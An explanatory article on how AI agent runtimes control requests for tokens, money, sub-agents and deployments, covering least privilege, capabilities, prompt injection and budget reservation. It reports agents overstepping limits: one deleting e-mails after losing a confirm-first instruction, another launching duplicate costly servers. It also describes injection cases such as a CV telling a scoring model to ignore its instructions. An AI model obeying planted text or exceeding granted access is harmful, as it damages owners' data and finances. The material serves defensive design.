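# How AI agent runtimes handle requests for compute, budget and sub-agents

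## What agents ask their runtimes for

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as searching files, running commands or sending messages. The software around the model, called the runtime, carries out those actions and limits how much the agent may spend, how many helper agents it may start and which systems it may access. Foster (2026) contrasts agents with older software in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A conventional program's behavior is mostly determined by code written beforehand. An agent decides what to do as it goes, so nobody knows at the start exactly what it will need, and it makes requests partway through.

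In a hypothetical but ordinary job, the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to find out why the checkout page sometimes charges customers twice, fix the fault and put the fix live. ("Owner" means the person or organisation that an agent works for and that sets its limits.) The agent starts with read and write access to one code repository and a budget of 400,000 tokens, the word fragments that model providers use to count and price text. After an hour it has read most of the payment code and has few tokens left, so it asks for 200,000 more. Then it asks to start two sub-agents, one to trace when the fault entered the code and one to write tests that reproduce it. Once the tests pass, it asks for permission to deploy, which means replacing the live version of the shop.

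These requests carry different risks. Extra tokens cost money, and the owner can calculate the largest possible bill in advance. The deployment costs almost nothing but could break the shop for every customer. The sub-agents carry both risks, because each needs tokens and some access to the repository. A runtime that starts a sub-agent therefore has to decide on both its budget, which limits how much it may use, and its permissions, which determine what it may do.

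### From the model's output to an action

The model cannot do any of this by itself because it only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes how the work is divided. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the required format for its inputs. To use a tool, the model replies with the tool's name and a set of arguments. Ordinary code reads that reply, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason, such as a cap on the length of its output.

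When the checkout agent "deploys", at first it has only written a few lines of text naming a deployment tool and a version number, and the shop is unchanged. Before running anything, the runtime can decide whether the operation may start, a decision called admission. Requests for tokens also go through admission, though often the agent doesn't make them explicitly. Each turn of the loop uses tokens, so a runtime that calls the model again has in effect admitted another small request.

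A runtime can intervene only in operations that it runs itself. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, where one request from the developer's application can trigger several searches before a response comes back. The application can enable the tool but takes no part in the individual searches. A limit on Anthropic's side interrupts a long run of searches, and the application may then send the conversation back to continue the work.

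### The possible answers, and who gives them

A runtime can cover the useful cases with five responses to a request. If it could only approve or deny, it would waste a lot of work. The checkout agent may need only some of the 200,000 tokens, or it may need a deployment that is acceptable but has to wait for a person to review it.

| Answer | What it could mean in the checkout task |
|---|---|
| Admit | Both sub-agents start at once. |
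| Admit a smaller amount | The agent gets 80,000 tokens, or one sub-agent. |
| Queue | A sub-agent waits until another job finishes and frees a place. |
| Escalate | The runtime holds the deployment and asks the shop's owner. |
| Refuse | The agent receives an error message and has to go on without. |

Current toolkits for building agents supply the parts for most of these. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, each tool call first goes through hooks, which are the developer's own code, and then through rules that deny certain calls or require asking before they run. The developer can write a function to decide the remaining calls. A hook that returns "allow" does not override the deny rules. Tencent's agent SDK has a similar function, which can also change a call's inputs when allowing it. A developer could use this to grant less than the agent requested, for example by changing a call for 200,000 tokens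 to one for 80,000. When the function denies a call, it returns a message in which the developer can explain what the agent may do instead.

A runtime can settle a request with a fixed rule or leave the decision to the parent agent or the owner. A rule such as "at most three sub-agents per task" is easy to apply and gives the same result every time, but it applies whether or not the third sub-agent is useful. The parent agent can judge that better. If the sub-agent writing tests runs short of tokens, the parent can give it more, but only from its own remaining budget. The owner decides what the rules leave open, especially actions that can't be undone.

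*AGATE* (2026), a design for defending agents against attacks that combine several harmless-looking steps, stops a request outright if it has been explicitly denied and requires approval if its authorisation is unresolved. When an operator is present, the runtime can ask for that approval. In unattended mode, it denies the request and keeps it for the operator to review. If the operator later approves, the agent receives a permission of limited scope. The shop's deployment would therefore go to the owner during the day, but at three in the morning it would be denied and kept for review. Sending every request to a person is not a solution either, because people who see many prompts tend to approve them.

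### Least privilege

Whoever writes the rules needs a standard for what an agent should hold. The usual one comes from Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), who argued in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit damage from accidents and errors, so the principle applies even when no one is malicious. It also shortens investigations. If only two programs could have deleted a file, an auditor needs to examine only those two.

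Two of their other principles matter nearly as much for a runtime. One is to check every access to every object, including during start-up and recovery. The other is to start with no permissions and add what the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for the second because its mistakes are easier to notice. An error in a rule that grants access tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, while an error in a rule that forbids access tends to let something through and can go unnoticed for a long time.

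The principle is hard to follow with agents because their jobs change. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. If the user only wants a summary of one project's open issues, the assistant needs just two read-only tools and access to that project's repository. A narrower token would fit that job, but the next job, repairing a failed build, requires writing code, and the one after that may involve a different repository. A token that covers everything the assistant might do therefore grants more access than any single job needs.

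Relying on models to use only the privileges they need has not worked well so far. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which a less privileged tool would have sufficed; 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged one in over 30% of cases. Many agents that people install on their own computers do not restrict their privileges at all. According to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), programs such as OpenClaw and Nanobot run with the full privileges of the user who launches them. Every stage inside the runtime has those privileges too, so no internal boundary contains a fault in one part.

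"The smallest set" can also mean several things for a single tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates these levels: which tools the model sees, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments the model may use, how much data the tool returns, and what a sub-agent receives. In the shop, the agent might see the deployment tool only after the tests pass, and be able to use it for only one application and one version. The sub-agent that traces the fault would never see the tool.

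### Access lists, capabilities and the confused deputy

Computer systems record permissions in two main ways. An access-control list sits with the object it protects and names everyone who may use that object. A capability sits with the user or program. Saltzer and Schroeder defined it as an unforgeable ticket whose presentation proves that the holder may have access to the object it names. (The word has nothing to do here with how able a model is.)

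Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that access-control lists and capabilities behave differently once programs are running, even though both can be drawn as the same table, read by column or by row. Under access-control lists, a program names a file and the system separately checks whether the program's user may open it. In the capability systems they favour, a single reference both identifies the file and gives the program the right to use it.

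The lists also produce what Miller and colleagues call ambient authority, authority that a program exercises without having selected it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens when the right person walks up. This is convenient, but someone can send that person to a door they shouldn't open, and it will open anyway.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. The staff gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX so that it could record statistics on how customers used the programming language. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file named BILL. Customers could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output, and one customer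 who had learned the name of the billing file supplied it. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every component had followed its rules. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to tell the operating system which one it meant to use. This made it a "confused deputy", a program that acts for others and uses its own authority for a purpose that authority was never meant to serve. The compiler could not reject all files in SYSX, because some customers might have legitimate access there, and checking for the name BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a way for a program to "switch hats" between its two authorities, but soon had applications that needed more than two.

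With capabilities, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and a customer who wanted debugging output would give it another for the output file. A customer with no right to BILL could not give the compiler a capability for that file.

Capabilities also suit programs that start other programs. Miller and colleagues point out that access-control lists in practice attach rights to user accounts. Capability systems can instead give each running instance its own set of rights. The checkout agent could give one sub-agent only read access to the repository's history and the other only write access to the test folder. Passing on a permission only in the same or a narrower form is called attenuation. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime design that borrows from operating systems, applies this rule whenever one agent process delegates to another.

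Confusion is still possible. Miller and colleagues add that a program that tries all its keys on a door until one fits is still at risk, even though it can tell the keys apart. The program has to remember what each key is for, and a language model is poorly suited to doing that reliably.

### Why the limits sit outside the model

An agent reads web pages, e-mails, error logs and comments in other people's code, and all of it enters the same stream of text as the owner's instructions. An attacker who can write into any of those sources can therefore try to give the agent orders, which is known as prompt injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) describes a recruiter's system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate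 for interview, and the model may comply.

The SQL injection of the title is an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this attack completely by sending the input through a channel that the database never treats as a command. Language models have no such channel, because they predict the next token from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and other text. David C therefore calls them "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully remove the weakness.

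A request to the runtime is therefore weak evidence of what the owner wants. Suppose someone has planted a comment in a third-party payment library, claiming that the tests need fifty parallel helpers or that this fix must go live at once. If the checkout agent reads the comment, it may ask for exactly that, in a well-formed call with a plausible reason. Parkinson and colleagues describe a similar reported case, in which an instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The agent's broad GitHub credential permitted every step. A credential that only allowed reading one repository would have blocked the attack, however the model interpreted the instruction.

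Writing the limits into the model's instructions does not solve this, because an instruction such as "Never deploy without asking" is only part of the text the model processes, and later text can work against it. Training a model to favour its owner's instructions, or marking outside text as untrusted, makes attacks less likely to succeed. David C still wants designers to put more weight on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do even after the model has gone wrong. Parkinson and colleagues similarly trust the component that issues credentials, and treat the model, everything it has read, its sub-agents and its tool servers as potentially hostile. This includes a parent agent's decisions about its sub-agents, so the runtime has to check them against limits that the parent cannot change.

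Zhang turns this into a rule for agents that load new skills or write their own tools as they work. Such an agent may change what it can ask for, but doing so must not change what it is authorised to affect. Before an operation starts, *Agent libOS* requires that the agent has a capability for it, the limits of the current task allow it, a fixed policy or a person has approved it, and enough budget remains. A person's approval cannot make up for a missing capability.

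Zhang does not claim that any of this stops hostile text from changing an agent's plans. A planted instruction will pass every check if it requires only what the agent already has. The checkout agent can write to the shop's repository, so the same comment in the payment library could lead it to add a new fault to the code without exceeding its budget or permissions.

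## Choosing what to limit and where to enforce it

An agent can also do expensive damage when nobody is attacking it. A global financial-services company had an agent reconciling anomalies in its accounting ledger. When the agent's formatting tool failed on a record with a corrupted null value (the marker for a missing entry), the agent kept trying to correct the record. In under an hour it made over 15,000 API calls (requests to a paid online service), ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) traces this account to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), on the news site Help Net Security, covers the same report.

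The agent was spending more than $800 a minute, making 250 calls a minute at an average of about $3.30 each. A single call at that price would not look odd. Whether a limit would have stopped the agent early depends on what the limit counts, how long a period it covers and which part of the system applies it.

### What to count

Microsoft, in a post about TokenOps, a system it built to control what agents spend, gives a formula for the cost of a run. A run is one task from the first model call to the last, including the work of any sub-agents. In symbols:

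cost = Σ (I × p + O × q)

The sum covers every model call in the run. I and O are the input and output tokens of a call, and p and q are their prices. The number of calls depends on how many steps the agent takes in sequence and how many sub-agents work in parallel.

A cap on the number of calls doesn't account for the growth in input during a run, which happens because each call sends the model the conversation so far. Suppose the checkout agent's first call sends 10,000 tokens and each later call sends 2,000 more than the one before. Counting input alone, n calls use 1,000n² + 9,000n tokens. The agent's budget of 400,000 tokens runs out after 16 calls, and the extra 200,000 it asks for would cover only four more. If one of those calls adds a 100,000-token log file to the conversation, every later call sends that file too.

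Each unit therefore misses something:

| What the runtime counts | What a cap on it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Growing conversations, very long answers | Fees for paid tools, a switch to a dearer model |
| Money | Costly runs of any shape | Anything whose price the runtime doesn't know |
| Model calls or steps | Loops | A few very large calls |
| Tool calls | Repeated searches and paid lookups | Long reasoning without tools |
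| Elapsed time | Jobs that hang or drift | Fast loops |

A money limit is the closest of these to what an owner cares about, but it depends on a price list. Docker's *Budget*, the documentation for spending limits in Docker Agent, explains that a model with no listed price adds nothing to the total. The program warns the developer, who can enter a price by hand. Someone who runs a model on a private server and sets only a money limit therefore has no working limit until they enter a price, whereas a token limit would work without one.

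Tool calls should have their own limit because the owner pays for them twice. *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, notes that the owner pays the outside service for the call and then pays the model provider to process the data it returns.

Designers of a time limit have to choose which time to count. Docker Agent adds up only the time its agents spend working. If it counted from the moment the user opened the program, a two-minute limit could run out while the agents were idle.

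None of these units measures progress. One TokenOps rule checks for it directly by detecting when an agent keeps repeating the same action with the same result. The rule first adds a corrective message to the conversation, then halts the run if the repetition continues. This comes closest to addressing the accounting agent's actual fault. It could still have missed the loop if each of the agent's attempted corrections differed slightly from the last, so it needs a cap on money or calls as a backup.

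### How long a limit should last

A limit on each call guards against a single enormous answer, but it would not have helped with the accounting agent, which made too many calls. AWS recommends limits over three longer spans. A limit on each cycle of the agent's loop catches a runaway loop, a limit on each task restricts the total work behind a single request, and a daily limit catches sustained high use.

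A limit on each span doesn't cap the total across spans. In Docker Agent, a budget covers a session, which may include many messages from the user, and resets only when a new session starts. If the shop's owner has a script that restarts the checkout agent in a new session whenever a test fails, a hundred sessions could each stay under their limit while the total goes far beyond what the owner intended.

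Catching slow spending also requires a limit that covers a longer period. Fortune (2026) interviewed a chief executive, Jenkins, who left an agent "cooking away" and found that it had cost about $1,000 in one weekend. Over 48 hours, that averages about 35 cents a minute. A limit on calls per minute would probably not have stopped the agent, but a daily limit of $100 would have stopped it on the first day.

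A monthly limit has the opposite weakness. The owner has to set it high enough for a month of ordinary work, so a single bad run can use all of it. Microsoft adds that such caps often rely on a total known only after the expensive run has finished.

The figures below estimate when various limits would have taken effect for the accounting agent. They assume that its calls were equal in price and evenly spread over an hour, and that the system counted each one immediately. The limits are illustrative, though the 25-call limit appears in one gateway's sample settings and the ten-minute limit in one of Docker's samples.

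| Limit | When the agent stops | Cost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 identical failures in a row | Under 1 second | $10 |
| 25 calls per run | 6 seconds | $83 |
| $100 per run | 7 seconds | $100 |
| $1,000 per day | 72 seconds | $1,000 |
| 10 minutes per run | 10 minutes | $8,300 |
| $20,000 per month | 24 minutes | $20,000 |

Almost any limit on calls or spending for a single run would have prevented most of the bill. Nobody knows in advance how many calls a difficult ledger needs, but the exact limit matters much less than having one. A cap of 25 calls might well interrupt legitimate work, while a cap of 500 would interrupt much less of it and would still have stopped this agent after two minutes, at a cost of about $1,700.

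Churchill also proposes a cap on the rate of calls. This works much like the limits in the table if reaching the cap halts the agent, but if the cap only slows it to 60 calls a minute, the agent would still have spent $200 a minute, or $12,000 in the same hour. AWS recommends throttling (slowing calls down) for sustained heavy traffic and cutoffs for individual runaway sessions.

The table doesn't cover the disrupted transactions. The agent could write to live billing databases, and even a few calls might have been enough to change the wrong record. A spending limit only reduces the number of chances for that to happen.

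### The prompt, the loop and the gateway

The prompt is the simplest place to put a limit, but also the weakest, because an agent can lose an instruction even when no attacker has tampered with it. ICAEW, the accountancy body, describes how Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. Yue had first tried the agent on a dummy inbox. In the real inbox, which was much bigger, the agent lost the instruction and deleted e-mails until Yue switched off the computer.

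Prompts can still give the agent a chance to finish gracefully. When a run has used about 80% of its budget, TokenOps can add a line telling the agent to answer from what it already has. If the agent carries on, ordinary code enforces the cap.

That code can sit in the agent loop, as it does in Docker Agent. The program totals the money, tokens and working time used by all agents in the session, including sub-agents. It checks the totals only between turns, so a turn can push a total over its limit before the program responds. When a total reaches its limit, the program stops the run and shows a message naming the setting responsible, without offering to continue. Docker regards a budget as a ceiling that the user set deliberately, so the user has to edit the configuration file to raise it. There are no limits unless the user configures them.

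A loop can count only the usage that passes through it. Microsoft had this problem with two agents that ran as separate processes, one doing research and the other summarizing it. Each process kept its own count, so a $2 cap on the run let each agent spend $2 while every local check passed. Microsoft fixed this by making both agents write to one shared record.

Another way to bring the counts together is a gateway, a server that passes requests from a company's applications to the model providers. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes one that can limit both the number of model calls in a session and their cost. Before each call, the gateway compares the session's spending with its budget. Once a session has gone over either limit, the gateway refuses further calls with the error code 429, "Too Many Requests". Many client libraries treat that code as a temporary fault and retry, so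 a developer should make the agent stop when it receives a 429.

Microsoft argues that gateways are the wrong place for this job. A gateway normally tracks spending by API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's application, but a single agent run may use several keys, providers and machines. The gateway would treat the accounting agent's 15,000 calls as 15,000 unrelated requests. Microsoft says this is a basic limit of the design and "isn't a missing feature".

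LiteLLM's session limits weaken that claim. The application attaches the same session identifier to every call, which is also how TokenOps recognises the calls of one run. A developer can configure LiteLLM to reject calls that have no identifier. Part of Microsoft's objection still holds, because the gateway depends on the application to label calls correctly. If the agent's code generates a new identifier on every retry, the count restarts from zero. The counters also expire after an hour by default, so a long job's count may be lost before the job finishes.

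TokenOps puts the check in a thin wrapper around each model call and tool call, and records the combined spending of all agents in a run. Most of its ten rules are meant to change what the agent does before stopping it. Microsoft tested them with a search tool that returned garbled web pages with the prices hidden, so the research agent kept searching for something it could never find. As spending rose, TokenOps first switched the agent to a cheaper model and told it to answer with what it had. It then lowered the length limit for the next call's answer, and halted the run when spending reached the cap. After a halt, TokenOps refuses all further calls from that run until an operator resumes it.

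In Microsoft's 27 trials, TokenOps reduced the average cost of a run from $0.068 to $0.014 and raised the number of runs that finished within the cap from 18 to 26. These are good results, but the test was small and compared TokenOps with no cost control. A plain cap of a few cents might have achieved much of the saving. Microsoft also acknowledges that a cost cap "can't tell a right answer from a wrong one", and the trials don't establish that the cheaper runs gave equally good answers.

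AWS recommends guarding against prompt injection by keeping the controls outside the agent's loop, and its product checks written rules at a gateway. Docker's loop already enforces its limits in ordinary code outside the model, so a separate gateway mainly helps when the agent can change files on the machine where its runtime runs.

### The provider's bill

Some spending never goes through the owner's software. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its servers and used them to call Claude models through AWS, and the agency was charged $14,000 in a single day. The attackers did not need the agency's own application, so limits inside it would not have stopped the calls, but AWS could have refused them.

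In InfoQ's other case, an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists. The agent decided it needed five large servers, then applied its setup template repeatedly, creating duplicates. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30, though AWS later accepted $1,894. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have handled the scan. A token budget would have been nearly useless, because ordering a large server takes no more tokens than ordering a small one. Stopping the agent would not have ended the charges either, since the servers would have kept running.

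Both victims learned about the spending from their bills because AWS's billing data can be up to 24 hours old. AWS Budgets, the company's ordinary budgeting tool, uses the same data, so an alert from it would have reached the accounting agent's owner long after the hour was over.

AWS's activity log records the launch of a server or a call to a model within minutes, so InfoQ advises owners to set alerts on those actions instead of waiting for the charges to appear. Better still, an owner can forbid large servers in any account that an agent uses. This would have blocked the DN42 agent's first request without anyone having to read an alert.

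### Alerts and hard caps

An alert notifies someone when spending reaches a set level but doesn't stop the spending, while a hard cap makes the service refuse further use. Cloud companies have long offered alerts, and several added caps during 2026.

Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that paid services should cap spending by default. Coding agents make it easy to start programs that use paid services, even for people who have never managed a cloud bill. If a warning arrives while the customer is asleep, the program can spend thousands more before they see it. Willison would let customers remove the cap, but only by ticking a prominent box to accept responsibility for the charges.

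The usual objection is that a cap can take down a working service. *The Sky's the Limit* (2023), a blog post on AWS spending limits written before most of these agents existed, lists this as the first drawback and adds that the right limit is hard to find. A shop that suddenly becomes popular may reach its limit, and then customers can't buy anything. Willison replies that most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of over $10,000. He is guessing what people want, and the guess is more likely to be true of a hobby project than of a large shop that takes $10,000 an hour.

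The spending limit AWS announced on September 16, 2026 shows how disruptive a cap can be. A project's owner sets a monthly limit of at least $20 or AWS's estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is greater. AWS sends notices when spending reaches 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit. At the limit, it stops everything in the project, and if the owner does nothing for 90 days, it permanently deletes the project's data. AWS says it designed the feature for experiments, learning and test systems, and recommends it for live services only where a brief pause is acceptable. So far, only a limited number of customers have it.

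Owners can also choose milder controls that start before the limit. About seven days before a project is forecast to reach it, AWS can block new resources; at five days it can pause idle ones; and at four it can pause whatever costs most. Because these controls depend on a forecast several days ahead, they suit a forgotten server whose costs build up steadily, but they can't act in time if an agent spends a month's budget in an hour. To pause a customised model running on reserved capacity, AWS deletes the capacity and the model's weights, so the owner has to train the model again.

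Google Cloud's spend caps, introduced in July 2026, are narrower and less disruptive. When a project reaches its cap for a service, Google blocks its calls to that service but leaves the underlying resources intact, according to heise's *Google Cloud hits the brakes on AI costs*. G-gen, a Japanese reseller, tried the feature that month and confirmed in *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ* (2026) that the service stopped at the limit. The service stays blocked until someone lifts the cap manually.

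Google Cloud's budget alerts can warn an owner about almost anything on the platform, but its newer spend caps can automatically stop only a few services. *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services, including the Gemini API and Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs. Each cap applies to one service in one project and always covers a calendar month. According to *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts*, an alert can cover an entire billing account and any period the customer chooses.

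A provider's cap also can't take effect faster than the provider measures spending. FinOps Weekly's *GCP Updates 2026-07-30* (2026) notes that Google's caps act on estimated costs, which avoids waiting for the final invoice but leaves some room for error. Morales reported in the magazine Tom's Hardware that an attacker obtained a Google Cloud customer's forgotten public key and sent 60,000 requests. The customer had a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap, but the bill reached $18,000.

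No provider can cap a team's total spending across providers. Torii, a software company, points out that Google doesn't know what the same team spends on Claude. Providers can also withdraw their caps. According to Torii, OpenAI removed its hard limits on API spending earlier in 2026 and restored them on July 22.

Much of the argument over outages comes from putting the agent and the live service under the same cap. If the checkout agent works in the same AWS project as the shop, a runaway test could trip the shared cap and take the shop offline. InfoQ recommends a separate account for each agent's work. The shop's owner could then put a low hard cap on the agent's account and rely on alerts and throttling for the shop. If the agent reaches its cap, the repair is delayed and some customers may still be charged twice, but the shop can keep taking payments.

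## Reserving and settling costs

Agents that share one spending record can still overspend together, because the runtime can't calculate the cost of a model call until the call has finished. The price depends partly on the length of the answer. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) contrasts this with quotas on computing clusters, where a job's resource requirements are known before the system admits it.

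Suppose the shop's owner has $10 left and four agents each want to start a call that may cost up to $3. The runtime checks the balance for each agent and finds $10 every time, because no call has finished and there is no spending to subtract yet. It lets all four start. If every call reaches its maximum, the four cost $12.

More frequent checks would not help, since the balance doesn't change while the calls are running. The runtime has to set money aside when it admits a call. This reservation covers the largest amount that the call may cost. When the call ends, the runtime replaces the reservation with the actual cost and frees the rest, which is called settlement. In the example, each of the first three calls turns out to cost $1.20:

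| Step | Spent | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any call | $0 | $0 | $10.00 |
| Agents A, B and C each reserve $3 | $0 | $9.00 | $1.00 |
| Agent D asks for $3 and the runtime refuses | $0 | $9.00 | $1.00 |
| A, B and C settle at $1.20 each | $3.60 | $0 | $6.40 |
| D asks again and reserves $3 | $3.60 | $3.00 | $3.40 |

Checking the free amount and reserving from it must be one indivisible step. Otherwise two agents could both find the last $3 free and both reserve it. Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which makes the second agent wait until the first has finished reserving.

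Khan reproduced the fault with three sub-agents sharing a cap of 60 units, each unit worth a thousandth of a cent. Every call cost 23 units. With a plain balance check, all three calls started in each of 30 trials, spending 69 units in total per trial. With a lock and a reservation of 31 units per call, only one call could start, because two would have needed 62. That version never exceeded the cap. Khan had set the model to give nearly the same answer every time, so the trials show how the fault works but don't measure how often it happens in practice.

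Khan also collected 110 reports and requests about agent budgets from public software projects, of which 63 were confirmed overruns. Khan attributed 11 of the 110 to delegation among agents and 27 to retry loops, which were the largest group. These counts are rough because a second rater often chose a different category. They suggest that simultaneous spending is a real fault but not the main reason agents overspend.

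### The largest possible overshoot

How far an agent can exceed its budget depends on when the runtime checks spending. Let B be the budget, c the largest cost of one call, n the number of agents working in parallel and k the most calls one sub-agent may make.

If the runtime compares recorded spending with B between calls, an agent can start a call whenever the record is below B, so it can overshoot by almost c. If n agents all start a call just before the record reaches B, the overshoot can approach n × c.

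Some runtimes check spending against the limit only before starting each sub-agent. If n sub-agents start when spending is just below the limit, and each makes k calls costing up to c, they can overshoot the limit by almost n × k × c. If nothing limits the number of calls, the overshoot has no upper bound.

A runtime that reserves the maximum cost admits a call only if

spent + already reserved + new reservation ≤ B

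The total on the left can't exceed B when a call starts. Settlement replaces the call's reservation with its actual cost. If no call costs more than its reservation, settlement can't raise the total, so the overshoot is zero.

| When the runtime checks | Largest overshoot | Four agents, $3 calls, up to 20 calls per sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Between calls | n × c | $12 |
| Before each sub-agent | n × k × c | $240 |
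| Before each call, with a reservation | 0 | $0 |

The first two rows don't depend on the size of the budget. If the owner had one cent left instead of $10, a check between calls would still admit all four calls, and they could cost $11.99 more than the owner had.

Khan compared a reservation with five existing ways of limiting an agent, using a task that made the agent retry repeatedly under a two-cent cap. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Three counted steps or turns, and the other two tracked money but checked it after each call. The reservation kept the agent within the cap in every run, including 160 further runs in which Khan let the model's answers vary.

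The reserving version was a library in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject code that copies a budget or spends it twice. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter that reserved the same amounts did equally well. The library helps when several agents share a budget and the programmer forgets to lock it, because the faulty program doesn't compile in Rust but runs and overspends in Python.

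### Three budgets that check too late

Many budgets in use do not reserve money. car_multi's *budget.rs*, part of an open-source library for coordinating agents, checks total spending before each new agent starts. According to the code's comments, the total can therefore exceed the limit by up to one agent's spending, or one batch's if several start together. All the agents in a batch pass the check before any has reported spending, so the money limit has no effect on the first batch.

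The library also allows a limit on the number of agents, and this limit is exact. Each new agent uses one place, which the runtime can reserve by deducting it before the agent starts.

Even the stated overshoot covers only the spending that agents report. car_multi does not measure tokens itself, and an agent that fails reports nothing. The agent that the user starts directly is exempt from the check, so that a budget of zero can't block the whole run. The comments say that a runtime can't guarantee more than this for a model it doesn't own. That is true if the runtime sees only each agent's final report, but a runtime that sends the model calls itself can reserve budget for each call.

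If car_multi refuses an agent that was only going to combine the others' answers, the library joins them without it, and the user still gets the work already paid for. If the refused agent was going to review the work, the run stops, because a verdict without a review would be worthless.

entelix, an open-source toolkit for building agents, has six limits on a run. It checks the number of model requests and the number of tool calls beforehand, in an indivisible step. It checks three token limits and a dollar limit after each call. Sub-agents add to the same totals as their parent, which avoids the separate counts that let Microsoft's two agents each spend the full cap.

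Developers can add a check that estimates the next call's cost and refuses the call if the estimate would take the total over the limit. Unlike a reservation, this check doesn't record the estimate. In the $10 example, all four agents' calls start because each check adds $3 to the same recorded total of zero. The check does prevent overshoot when only one call runs at a time.

A developer can easily mistake a late check for a reservation. *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) describes two tests that the software company Orbyt Labs ran in September with a one-cent ceiling. The runs stopped only after their estimated usage had reached $0.478471 and $0.4000276, about 48 and 40 times the ceiling. These were estimates, not invoiced amounts, because Orbyt was using a subscription. Orbyt's test protocol called the mechanism a reservation, but Bartak concludes from the records that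 it stopped the runs after they had crossed the limit. A real reservation would have refused the first operation if it could cost more than a cent. The agent would then have done no work, which is the correct result for a budget that small.

### Accounting in Agent libOS

Agent libOS, the runtime design modelled on operating systems, reserves budget before each action and records the reservation in a database so that the record survives a crash. Suppose the sub-agent that writes tests for the shop is about to make a model call of at most 16,000 tokens. It has 50,000 tokens left, and its parent, the checkout agent, has 120,000.

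1. **Preflight check.** The runtime rejects the call if it can't fit. This check holds nothing, so two agents may both pass it and compete for the same tokens.
2. **Reservation.** In a single database transaction, the runtime reserves 16,000 tokens and records that it intends to make the call. It hasn't contacted the model provider yet.
3. **Dispatch.** The runtime confirms that the agent's permissions still hold, then sends the request.
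4. **Outcome.** The runtime records whether the call succeeded, failed or ended in a way it can't determine.
5. **Settlement.** If the call used 9,000 tokens, the runtime charges 9,000 and frees the other 7,000.

The runtime applies each charge to the agent that makes the call and to every agent above it. Suppose a sub-agent has a budget of 50,000 tokens and its parent has 120,000. If the sub-agent makes a call that reserves 16,000 tokens, it has 34,000 free during the call and its parent has 104,000. If the call uses only 9,000, they have 41,000 and 111,000 after settlement. Ten sub-agents with 50,000 tokens each could use no more than 120,000 between them, because every charge also counts against the parent's budget.

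These budgets cover tokens, calls, data transferred and processor time, but not money. If a network fault makes the runtime send a request twice, it records both attempts as part of one call. In Zhang's tests with a real model, 189 calls took 195 attempts. Zhang therefore warns that the totals don't exactly match the provider's bill.

### When nobody knows whether a call ran

A crash between dispatch and settlement leaves a reservation with no recorded result. Suppose the checkout agent is refunding a customer who paid twice, and the runtime crashes just after sending the request to the payment company. The customer may or may not have received the money. If the runtime treats the refund as failed and repeats it, the shop could refund the customer twice.

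When Agent libOS restarts, it decides from its own records:

| What the runtime finds | What it concludes | What it does with the reservation |
|---|---|---|
| No record of an intended call | It never sent the request | There is none to settle |
| A recorded intention, and proof that it never sent the request | Nothing happened outside | Frees all of it |
| A recorded intention, and the request may have gone out | The outcome is unknown | Charges the maximum, unless it has a better measurement |

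When a call times out or gets no reply, the runtime treats its outcome as unknown and does not repeat it. The runtime can request a receipt from the provider if the developer has set up a way to do so. Otherwise the outcome stays unknown, and a long-running task may stop and flag itself for an operator. The runtime checks for receipts before it clears old reservations, since a receipt might show that a call never started.

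Zhang tested crashes at six points in this process, using a separate ledger to record what the provider had received. In all six cases, the runtime restarted without resending any call that had already gone out. This does not guarantee that every outside action happens exactly once. A refund with an unknown outcome may never have happened, in which case someone has to notice and send it.

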